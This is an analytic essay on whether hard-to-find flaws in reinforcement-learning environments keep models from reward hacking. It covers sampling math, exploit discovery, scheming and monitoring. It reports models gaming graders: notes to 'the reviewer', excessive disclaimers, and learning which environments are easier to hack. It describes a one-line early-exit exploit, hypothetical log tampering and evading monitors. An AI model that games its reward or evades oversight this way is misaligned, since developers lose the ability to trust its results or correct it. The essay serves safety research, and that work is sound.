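# Whether Hard-to-Find Flaws in Training Environments Can Hold Back Stronger AI Models

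## What separates an obscure exploit from a hard one

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it does and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train language models, which first learn to predict text, to write software, solve mathematics problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. The scores usually come from programs or other models, and these scorers have flaws that sometimes let a model get a high score without doing the work. Many flawed tasks still give good results because the model never comes across the flaw during training. It is an open question how much protection this offers, and whether it lasts when developers train a stronger model on the same tasks or train for longer.

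### From reward to behaviour

A model in training is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. When a language model gets a prompt, it assigns probabilities to a vast number of possible answers and samples one. At each training step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, a grader gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with higher rewards more likely.

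GRPO, a common version of the algorithm, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update pushes the policy towards or away from that answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used groups of eight answers. Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. If it accepts one of the eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of the six has an advantage of about 0.5. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

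The algorithm has no access to the reason an answer scored well. It also uses only the answers the policy samples, so an answer that would earn full marks but is never sampled has no effect on the weights.

A training environment consists of the task, the software it runs in and the grader. The grader may be a set of tests, a simulator's score or another model acting as judge, and it measures a proxy for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of passing unit tests, which are small programs that check code on known cases, as a proxy for working code. An exploit is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the environment and not by doing the task as intended, and reward hacking is the use of exploits. The AI developer Anthropic also uses the term specification gaming for satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its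 spirit.

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a road map and the names of two towns and returns the length of the shortest route between them. The grader loads the function into a test program, which calls it on twenty maps and compares each answer with the right one. If any answer is wrong, the program stops with an error code. If the program ends with code zero, which normally means that nothing went wrong, the grader gives a reward of 1. Whoever wrote the grader assumed that only a full set of right answers could produce a zero. But a submitted function can consist of one line that shuts the program down with code zero. When the first test calls this function, the program ends before comparing any answers, and the grader gives a reward of 1.

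If seven honest attempts in a group fail and the eighth contains that line, the line gets an advantage of 2.5, and training reinforces whatever led the policy to write it. If the seven honest attempts also succeed, the line gets no advantage. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most when the task is hard for the policy to solve honestly.

### Two kinds of protection

Suppose developers train a policy on the map task for a month and the early exit never turns up. Either obscurity or hardness would explain the clean logs, so developers can't tell from the logs which it is. Obscurity protects only until someone finds the exploit, whereas hardness is a stated limit on how well any adversary with a given budget can do, even one that knows the system's design.

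The clause about knowing the design goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. Under his second rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, so only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly, saying that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. In the 1970s Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to computer systems in general, writing that protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" (quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Friday Star Wars*, 2005). Secrecy can still help, but enemies capture equipment and bribe clerks. An army that relied on a secret design must then replace the whole system, while one that relied on a secret key only has to pick a new key.

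Cryptographers turn the principle into a claim with numbers in it. They first fix what access the adversary has and what counts as a break. Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, then uses three quantities: the size n of the problem, a limit t on the adversary's computing time, and a probability ε. The claim is that on problems of size n, no adversary running for at most t succeeds with probability above ε. For factoring, where the problem is to recover two secret primes p and q from their product N, it reads:

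Pr[A(N) = (p, q)] ≤ ε, for every algorithm A that runs for at most t.

The probability covers both the random choice of N and any random choices A makes. The most important words are "every algorithm", because they include methods nobody has thought of yet.

Such a limit is not a promise of safety for ever, and its holder can see in advance where it gives out. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, gives a bound for a standard way of attaching a tag to a message so that the receiver can detect tampering. An adversary who has seen q tagged messages, each n blocks long, can forge a new tag with probability at most

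ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2^l,

where l is the block length in bits of the underlying cipher and ε is the chance of telling that cipher apart from a random function. Put in a block length of 64 and messages of 16 blocks. After about a million messages the second term is roughly 1 in 22,000. After 67 million it is nearly 1 in 5. A bank that uses the scheme can read off when to change its keys.

The value of ε usually rests on an assumption, because for almost every interesting task, Naor writes, hardness "must be assumed rather than proved". One exception is the one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message. A security proof in cryptography is normally a reduction, an argument that anyone who broke the scheme could also break some simpler building block. Bellare finds the term "provable security" somewhat misleading for this reason, and *Cryptographic Assumptions* (Goldwasser and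 Kalai, 2015) concludes that such proofs are only as good as the assumptions underneath them. Cryptographers come to trust an assumption when it withstands public attempts to break it. Naor proposes that designers publish challenges that anyone may try and whose solutions are easy to check. For factoring, checking a solution takes little more than one multiplication.

Even well-tested cryptographic assumptions can fail. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, earlier that year, researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature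 scheme, without affecting any system in production. So cryptography, like training environments, has not been proved secure, but people knew which assumptions they were relying on. When some of those assumptions failed, replacement standards based on different mathematics already existed, and both companies brought forward their move to them.

For the map task, the same kind of claim would be that no policy drawing at most t samples earns the reward without computing routes, except with probability ε. Under Kerckhoffs's standard, the adversary knows how the grader works, so it writes the one-line exit and succeeds at the first attempt. The claim is therefore false for any ε below 1. We can test whether an exploit is obscure or hard by revealing the design and checking whether the success rate jumps.

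Failed attacks are weaker evidence of security for an environment than for a cipher. Every blind guess at a random 128-bit key has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, however clever the guesser. But the chance that a policy writes the early exit depends on how much test code it has read and what it associates with the prompt. A different model may be a thousand times more likely to write it, and no one has stated a limit on that increase.

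Developers could rebuild the map task to support a claim that it is hard to exploit. The grader would draw twenty fresh maps after the policy has submitted its function, run the function on a separate machine, and accept only a number in return. If the right answers are independent and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, a function that ignores the map passes all twenty tests with probability 100^−20, or 1 in 10^40, no matter who wrote it. The claim still depends on the function being unable to reach the grader from its own machine. Ordinary software enforces that separation, and flaws in such software have often stayed hidden for years.

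### Existence, finding and use

People arguing about flawed environments often conflate three questions: whether an exploit exists, whether a given policy can find it, and whether that policy will use it. The map task shows how the answers can differ.

Whether an exploit exists depends only on the environment. Rebuilding the grader removes the early-exit exploit no matter which model is being trained.

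Whether a policy finds an exploit depends on both the environment and the policy. A small model that has hardly ever written a shutdown command inside a function may answer the map task a million times without producing one, while a larger model trained on a lot of test code may produce one in every thousand answers. A policy can also find an exploit without understanding it. It might write the shutdown command as a clumsy way to handle a map with no route and collect the reward by accident, and the update that follows would be the same as if it had understood the exploit.

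A model may also find an exploit and not use it. A strong model asked to review the grader may identify the exit code as a flaw, then write a legitimate routing algorithm when given the task. Perhaps earlier training made it disinclined to cheat, or perhaps the prompt included an instruction not to.

Experimenters can measure exploit propensity, the probability that one sampled response from a given policy contains the exploit. This depends on both whether the policy has found the exploit and whether it uses it, so a count of zero may mean either that the policy has not found the exploit or that it has found it but does not use it. A more capable model should be more likely to find the exploit, but whether it is also more likely to use what it finds depends on what else the developers trained into it. This may partly explain why Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models reward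 hack more often.

Lyu and colleagues report a case in which a policy failed to find an exploit that existed. They used language models to judge answers to mathematics problems, and one judge accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as correct on 63% of problems. A policy trained against this judge for 300 steps produced 76,800 answers. Only five fell into any of the 14 families of junk answer that the experimenters were tracking, and the policy never learned to exploit the judge. The experimenters then fine-tuned the policy on examples containing such junk answers before training it against the same judge. This time it learned to exploit the judge in all three runs on hard problems.

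### The link to scheming

Much of the interest in unfound exploits comes from the study of scheming, in which a policy behaves well in training to advance goals its developers did not intend. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines schemers more narrowly, as models that understand how their developers are training them and aim for reward in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% that a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model trained by the standard methods of the time would be a schemer in this sense.

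One hopeful argument looks at what training pays for. Let h be the average reward for doing the tasks honestly and well. An aligned policy earns h. A scheming policy that plays along does the same work but also has to reason about its long-term plan and watch for its chance, which Carlsmith thinks may cost it some performance. Call the cost c, so that it earns h − c. Now add exploits that the scheming policy will take and the aligned policy will not. If they come within reach on a fraction p of tasks and each adds g to the reward, the scheming policy earns

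h + pg − c.

When no exploit is within reach, p is zero and the scheming policy does no better than the aligned one, perhaps slightly worse, so training doesn't favour it. Once pg exceeds c, training favours the scheming policy.

Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to an essay on how AI might take over, describes that pressure through an imaginary model called Alex. Alex might edit the logs that human evaluators read, or tamper with the software that records their scores. If it tried either even once while exploring, the reward would strengthen whatever inclination had led to the attempt. *Appendices* treats such tampering as more speculative than gentler ways of exploiting human bias, partly because a model with long-range aims might pass up an exploit for fear of discovery. It also grants that developers could conceivably design a narrow set of tasks on which honest, helpful behaviour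 always earns the most reward, but expects this to be difficult.

Even if the premise of the argument from reward holds, closing off exploits removes only one of the pressures towards scheming. Equal reward does not remove an existing scheming policy, and c may be too small to matter. Carlsmith worries that a very wide range of goals would lead a model to perform well in training, so training could produce one of them without any exploit to reward it. Exploits also favour models whose only goal is a high score on the current task, and these are not schemers.

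The premise also has to hold for the policy being trained now. Developers mostly learn that an environment is clean by looking at what earlier models did in it. If last year's model gave a million independent answers to the map task and none contained the early exit, we can be 95% confident that its chance of producing the exit was below about three in a million. That bound applies only to last year's model on that task. This year's model starts with different tendencies, and every update changes them, so the exploit has to stay out of reach throughout the run, not only at its start.

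## How long reinforcement learning should take to find a rare exploit

How long an exploit stays out of reach depends partly on how many answers the policy samples. Suppose each training step draws N responses, a fraction p of them contain the exploit, and the grader accepts such a response with probability a. The policy then earns N·p·a rewards per step through the exploit, on average. Lyu and colleagues call this product the exposure. If p stays fixed, the first rewarded exploit takes about

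1/(N·p·a) steps.

Suppose N = 10,000 and the grader always accepts the exploit (a = 1). If a policy writes the exploit once in a billion responses, the exposure is 0.00001 and the average wait is about 100,000 steps. If a second policy writes it once in 100,000 responses, the average wait is about ten steps. The chance that T steps pass without a rewarded exploit is about e^(−N·p·a·T). The first policy therefore has a 99% chance of never hitting the exploit in a run of 1,000 steps, while the second has less than a 1% chance of going 50 steps without a rewarded exploit.

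Developers also can't safely ignore a large number of rare flaws, even if they could ignore any one of them. If a collection of training tasks contains 1,000 separate flaws, and each turns up in one response in a billion across the whole collection, the policy should hit one of them after about 100 steps.

### Why a secret key is different

A grader could instead reward anyone who supplies a random 128-bit secret, which is one of about 3.4×10^38 possibilities. A policy that makes 10,000 guesses a step for 100 million steps makes 10^12 guesses, and its probability of success is about 3×10^−27, however skilled it is. This limit holds unless the secret leaks. If a log file on the policy's machine contains the secret, p becomes the probability that the policy opens the file and copies the string, and that probability could have almost any value.

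The early exit in the map task has no such limit, because its frequency depends on the policy. If the next policy writes it 10,000 times as often, the wait falls from 100,000 steps to ten with no change to the environment.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, express reinforcement learning's dependence on the starting model as a coverage coefficient. For each possible response, they divide the best policy's probability of giving it by the starting model's, and they take the largest ratio. If the best policy always uses an exploit that the starting model writes with probability p, the coefficient is about 1/p. Informally, the coefficient is the number of responses one has to sample from the starting model to get a high reward by chance.

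They prove that any algorithm in their framework needs at least about that many samples, unless a strong penalty keeps the trained policy close to the starting model. Deliberate exploration can reduce the number of answers that need grading, but not the number the model has to generate. The proof covers a simple class of policies, so it is only a guide to real training. The bound applies to every algorithm in the framework, as a cryptographer would want, but it depends on the starting model, so developers have to work it out again when they switch to a stronger one.

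### From the first hit to a habit

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model to do mathematics. An older method, PPO, usually trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward. The update applies an answer's advantage to every token, or word fragment. If an answer contains nineteen lines of legitimate routing code and then a shutdown command, training reinforces all twenty lines.

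When one answer in a group of G earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 1/G and the sample standard deviation is 1/√G, so the lone success has an advantage of (G − 1)/√G. In a group of eight, this is about 2.5, as in the map example, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.35. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a lone success would get about 7.9. If an exploit is the only success in its group, it gets the same advantage whether its probability was one in a hundred or one in a billion.

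Most of the delay comes from waiting to sample a first success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) helps to show this by analysing an idealised GRPO that uses the exact probability of success and finds the best possible policy at each iteration. If the probability of success starts above zero, it always ends higher than it began. With the smoothing constant from Mroueh's plots and the penalty weight from *DeepSeekMath*, the formula gives a rise from one in a billion to nearly 1 in a single iteration. Real GRPO has to estimate the success rate from a group of sampled answers, so it can't start raising that rate until it samples a success.

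One hit is also rarely enough to make the exploit a habit. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards from an exploit before its use passed their threshold for onset. A toy calculation shows how the two delays are related. Suppose each rewarded exploit multiplies p by a factor r, and nothing else changes p. Each wait is then shorter than the one before, and the exploit takes over after roughly

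1/(N·p·a) × r/(r − 1) steps.

If each hit doubles p, takeover takes about twice as long as the wait for the first hit. If each hit raises p by only 1%, takeover takes about 100 times as long as that wait, so a policy that first hits the exploit after ten steps would need about 1,000 steps to adopt it. In both cases, the time to takeover is inversely proportional to exposure, which is close to what Lyu and colleagues measured.

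The toy calculation favours the exploit, because in real training other updates change p between hits. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare success. If s is the total probability of a rewarded answer, including the exploit, the chance is

(1 − p)^G − (s − p)^G − (1 − s)^G.

If the policy solves a task half the time and finds the exploit once in 100,000 attempts on average, 99% of groups of eight attempts reinforce honest answers and omit the exploit. In a simplified model with a fixed list of actions, Plyusov and colleagues show that such updates can make the unsampled successes rarer even while the overall success rate rises.

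Language models show a similar narrowing. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, trained small models on problems with several correct answers. For one of these models, solutions became less varied after training in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three algorithms and five kinds of problem. Before training, this model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way, and afterwards it did so for as few as 22.

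Much stronger models can also produce a narrow range of solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for 512 answers to each of a set of programming problems, which had several hundred valid solutions on average. The model found between one and four. A capable model can therefore give many answers without searching widely, because it keeps repeating the same few solutions.

These experiments tracked legitimate solutions, but GRPO treats an exploit that earns the same reward in the same way. On tasks the policy can already solve, training may therefore make an exploit it hasn't found even less likely to be sampled. This protection is weakest on tasks the policy can't solve, because there are no legitimate solutions to reinforce instead. Training on other tasks can also raise p, for example by teaching the policy to write more test code.

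### Exploits that need many steps in a row

The early exit takes one line. A different exploit might require the policy to find the grader's folder, identify the file with the right answers, get permission to read it and copy the answers in the right format, with no reward until the end. If an exploit has k steps and the policy gets each one right with probability q, then p = q^k.

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) illustrates the problem with an old video game. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. Random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps.

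For an exploit with 20 steps, again with 10,000 responses per training step and a grader that always accepts it, the calculation gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Exploit propensity | Average wait for the first hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^−20 | 10^16 training steps |
| 30% | 3.5×10^−11 | about 2.9 million training steps |
| 50% | 9.5×10^−7 | about 105 training steps |
| 90% | 0.12 | the first training step |

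A policy that guesses is very unlikely to find an exploit that takes twenty exact steps, but one that knows what to do at each step can find it with little delay. The table probably overstates how well some models would do, because errors can build up faster than multiplying the success rates for each step predicts. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested a small model that solved 83% of single school mathematics problems. When they chained two problems together, so that the second needed the answer to the first, the model solved 35%, where multiplication predicts 69%. With five in a chain, it solved under 4%, where multiplication predicts 39%.

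The exponential wait comes from trying actions at random, and a better search method can remove it. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) compares two ways of exploring a chain of N steps with a possible reward at the end. An agent that tries actions at random needs about 2^N attempts to learn the chain. An agent that assumes the reward is there until it learns otherwise needs at most N. With 30 steps, the first agent needs about a billion attempts and the second needs at most 30.

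Exploration bonuses can work even when the early steps are penalized. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a test with two combination locks, in which each correct move brings a small penalty and random exploration reaches a high reward with probability 10^−H for a lock of length H. An agent with an exploration bonus still reached the end of one lock, but it often got the smaller of the two rewards because it hadn't explored both locks.

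A demonstration also helps. Salimans and Chen started their agent just before the end of a recorded game, let it learn the last move, and then gradually moved the starting point back. In a simple test environment, this cut the learning time from exponential to quadratic in the number of steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration. It took advantage of the fact that a key reappears after a while, which the experimenters hadn't known.

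Partial reward has a similar effect. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a tree of reasoning steps in which few paths lead to the right answer. Learning to solve an H-step problem takes at least about 2^H/H samples if only the final answer earns reward, but about H samples are enough if the correct steps before the first mistake also earn reward. For 30 steps, that is 36 million samples versus 30, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a sample of 3,000 wrong answers, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, so failed attempts often contain something to reward.

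Easier tasks can also prepare a policy for harder ones. Motwani and colleagues trained their model on chains of up to three problems, and its accuracy on chains of four rose from 7% to 16%. Training only on the longest chains did not produce this gain, because too few attempts earned any reward. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that models shown parts of a solution learned to solve problems that they could not solve with imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training can find behaviour that the starting model never samples.

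Training environments can accidentally provide the same kinds of help with finding exploits, although none of these experiments trained models to find them. A policy trained on bug reports about test software may already have learned several of the steps. Ordinary programming tasks teach it to search folders and edit files. If the grader rewards each passing test, the policy also gets some reward for each test it defeats, so it can learn a long exploit one piece at a time. Developers could reward only complete solutions, but the policy would then also take longer to learn honest solutions to hard tasks.

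### What the existence theorems prove

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show that developers can rarely write a reward with no exploits, so that p is zero for every policy. They compare a true reward, which measures what the developers want, with a proxy reward. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

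One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must clean the same rooms every day, switching to a different set of rooms can never raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Switching can do both if the robot is allowed to act randomly. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on 90% of days. On average, its proxy reward is 0.9 and its true reward is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

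Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose the available policies contain an open set, meaning they include some policy and every sufficiently small variation on it. Then a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is the same for every policy. This holds even when considering only policies that score well on the proxy. If there are finitely many policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects.

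*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result to simulators that wrongly predict what an action will do. The proof compares how changing the policy affects the simulated score and the real score. The simulator is exploitable if some small change raises one score and lowers the other. If no policy has such a change, the two scores must rank all policies identically. For simulators, even limiting the choice to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety from exploitation.

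It is less clear what this result means for language models. A model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent may not include every small variation on any one policy. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets that lack these variations, and the result holds for some and fails for others.

Even where the theorems apply, they prove only that an exploit exists, and p could be 0.1 or 10^−900. They also cover trivial cases, such as a robot that cleans the kitchen slightly less often. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they leave the chance of encountering a bad policy to future work.

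*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives one limit that holds for every policy, however capable. Let δ be the simulator's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as a difference in probability, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. If policies plan over fewer than about √(ε/δ) steps, one policy can't beat another by more than ε in the simulator and lose to it by more than ε in reality. For this to hold with ε = 1 over 100 steps, δ has to stay below about 1 in 10,000.

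But δ is the worst error anywhere in the simulator. If a simulator is perfect except for one glitch in a state no policy has ever reached, δ can still be close to 1, and the guarantee then covers little more than a single step. This limit is the same whether a policy would reach the glitch once in ten attempts or once in 10^20.

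## Arguments for leaving unfound exploits alone, and the replies

Developers can't remove every exploit from a large collection of environments, and searching for very rare ones takes time they could spend fixing flaws their models already use. They may therefore choose to fix only the exploits that show up in training.

### An exploit that never appears teaches nothing

The simplest argument for leaving unfound exploits alone is that training can reinforce only what the policy samples. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that when every answer in a GRPO group fails, the rewards contribute nothing to the update. If the policy never writes the early exit in the map task, training never reinforces it.

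So it matters whether reinforcement learning can teach a model behaviour that it would not have sampled before training. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2025, mostly using evidence from mathematics and programming problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current reinforcement learning does not extend what a model can solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the starting models overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 attempts at each problem in one set, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. The starting models were also already likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Training on solutions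 written by a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

Later results point the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training, describes a starting model that solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning it solved 19, and the ten it had failed stayed unsolved, so the developers cancelled a longer run. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model through 13 checkpoints and found that its internal signs of noticing a reasoning mistake did not get clearer. The research group EleutherAI reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that it first tried to produce reward hacking in Qwen 3 coding models by reinforcement learning alone, and failed.

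Training can bring some problems within a model's reach even when it reduces the total number the model can solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a model had failed 256 times before training. Some became solvable early in an ordinary training run, while a larger number of other problems dropped out of reach. For a developer worried about exploits, the gains matter more than the total, because one newly reachable exploit may be enough to cause harm.

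Chen and colleagues also trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. They score a wrong answer at −1, so a group of failures changes the weights unless the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The change makes the failed answers less likely and everything else, including unsampled exploits, slightly more likely.

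The clearest case of new behaviour comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a small language of symbols with known rewriting rules and trained a model from scratch on single rewrites. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the right final symbol. The harder problems needed more single rewrites than the length limit allowed, so the model could solve them only by combining several rewrites into one. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it had learned to combine the rewrites it already knew and could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

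The same thing happened when Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, was trained to simplify logic circuits. Before training, it rarely solved circuits that required combining steps, even in 1,024 attempts. After training, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning combines skills into new ones if the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies what the model can already do.

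Longer training may matter too. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long runs on varied tasks, extended what models could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. In November 2026, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* still called the question open. It found that hard problems extend a model's abilities the most, but training on them for too long harms performance on easier ones.

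Theory gives some support to both sides. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse a simplified model that must produce one correct sequence of words. Much like Foster and colleagues, they find that the number of attempts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the starting model's chance of producing that sequence. If the starting model does no better than guessing, this number grows exponentially with the sequence's length, unless each correct word earns a reward.

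### What the dispute means for exploits

Both camps test what a model can do with a few hundred or a thousand attempts per problem, but a training run can sample millions of answers. After 256 failures, we can be 95% confident only that the model's success rate is below about 1.2%. An exploit that appears once in 100,000 answers has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 256 attempts. If it works on many tasks, a run of 10 million answers should contain it about 100 times. An exploit can therefore be within what the starting model already produces, in Yue and colleagues' sense, even if no one has seen it.

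If Yue and colleagues are right, developers can at least audit the starting model by sampling it heavily and checking which exploits it produces. When Lyu and colleagues did this for their judges, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of the junk patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that later took over in their seeded runs. The audit correctly predicted a clean run, but only for that starting model.

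If Abdulsalam and colleagues' result also holds for exploits, such an audit can miss some of them. A starting model may often search for folders, open files and copy their contents on ordinary tasks, yet never search for the grader's folder, open the answer file and copy its contents all in one attempt. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) adds that learning on tasks a model can sometimes solve may carry over to tasks on which it had earned no reward.

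In their experiment, the grader checked only the format and the final symbol, so an answer with an invalid rewrite could still earn the reward. GRPO nevertheless kept invalid rewrites rare. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to GRPO discouraging whatever is more common in failed answers than in successful ones to the same prompt. A method that only imitated successful answers produced far more invalid rewrites. GRPO would not offer the same protection against the early exit, which succeeds every time.

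In at least one setting, models trained with reinforcement learning have found real loopholes without being told to look for them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models that were trained on simulated regulations and rediscovered loopholes that institutions had since closed. The loopholes they found were more specific and feasible than those found by a search that left the weights unchanged. Some of these loopholes may have been described in the models' pretraining data, so the result doesn't settle the dispute, but most developers also train models whose pretraining data is just as broad.

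### Runs end, and developers can step in

A developer might accept that an exploit will turn up eventually but not worry, because every run is finite and will probably end before a very rare exploit appears. Stopping early can also sacrifice little performance. In Chen and colleagues' run, the model's single-attempt score on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data.

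But developers choose the length of a run for other reasons, and new behaviour can appear late in training. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' symbol language, combined rewrites began to rise only after about 5,000 training iterations and became the main method at about 12,500. Anyone who stopped at 4,000 would have concluded that the model couldn't learn them. If developers continue training from the same weights, the policy also keeps any progress it has made towards an exploit.

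When an exploit appears during a run, its use usually grows gradually, which gives developers time to react. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

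This approach depends on detecting the exploit soon enough. Suppose a policy gives 10,000 answers per step and a monitor reads 100 of them, recognising half of the exploits it reads and wrongly flagging 1% of the honest answers. When 1% of answers contain the exploit, the monitor raises one correct alert every two steps and about one false alert every step, so the correct alerts are easy to dismiss as noise. When 10% of answers contain it, the monitor raises five correct alerts per step. But if use of the exploit doubles every ten steps and the grader always accepts it, the policy has by then received about 14,000 rewards for it.

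Reading all the answers would produce the first correct alert sooner, but it would also produce about 100 false alerts per step. Someone would have to sort through these, and Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags. Responding quickly helps only after the monitor has raised a flag. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

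The assumption that the monitor recognises half of the exploits is also optimistic for a flaw nobody knows about. If the monitor relies on the same check as the grader, it will accept the same wrong answers. Developers therefore need a second source of evidence, such as hidden tests or a person who reads the code.

Fixing the environment does not undo what the policy has learned, so developers also need a checkpoint from before the exploit spread. Even then, the policy may find another exploit. When Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by blocking one junk pattern in advance, the policy learned to exploit a different one in all four runs. Noticing and patching exploits can keep a run under control, but this relies on a good monitor rather than on exploits being hard to find.

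### Making exploits a bad bet

Another defence is an analogy with policing. A city doesn't need to make theft impossible if thieves usually get caught, and an environment may not need to be free of exploits if attempts to use them usually lose reward.

Suppose an honest attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability s and otherwise 0. An exploit earns 1 if nobody catches it and −L if somebody does, and the chance of being caught is c. Honest work then pays better on average when

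c > (1 − s)/(1 + L).

If the policy solves the task honestly 80% of the time and the penalty equals the reward, catching just over 10% of exploits is enough to make exploiting score lower on average than an honest attempt. On a task the policy can never solve honestly, developers have to catch more than half of exploits, or raise the penalty to nine times the reward and catch more than 10%. Exploits are therefore hardest to deter on impossible tasks, and Anthropic counts such tasks among the training defects that contribute most to misbehaviour.

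The formula uses a single value of c, but c can vary between environments, and a policy may learn where it is low. Suppose developers catch 90% of exploits in nine out of ten environments and none in the tenth, or 81% overall. With a penalty equal to the reward and s at 50%, a policy that can't tell the environments apart loses an average of 0.62 per attempted exploit and earns an average of 0.5 from honest work. A policy that can tell them apart can work honestly in the nine and cheat in the tenth. This raises its overall average from 0.5 to 0.55, so training rewards it for learning to distinguish them.

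At least one production model has learned a difference of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to hack from those that were harder to hack, and that this distinction grew during training. When the testers altered the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

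Developers can make unguarded environments harder to recognise by inspecting randomly chosen attempts and by returning to environments where they have caught cheating before. But random inspection works only if the inspector can recognise the exploit. If no one has noticed a flaw, c may be close to zero however often someone looks. A policy also gets no penalty for an exploit it has never tried, so any deterrence has to carry over from other exploits.

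Penalizing the exploits a monitor catches can reinforce the ones it misses. When Anthropic added real-time monitoring to its riskier training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### Policies that reason about their grader

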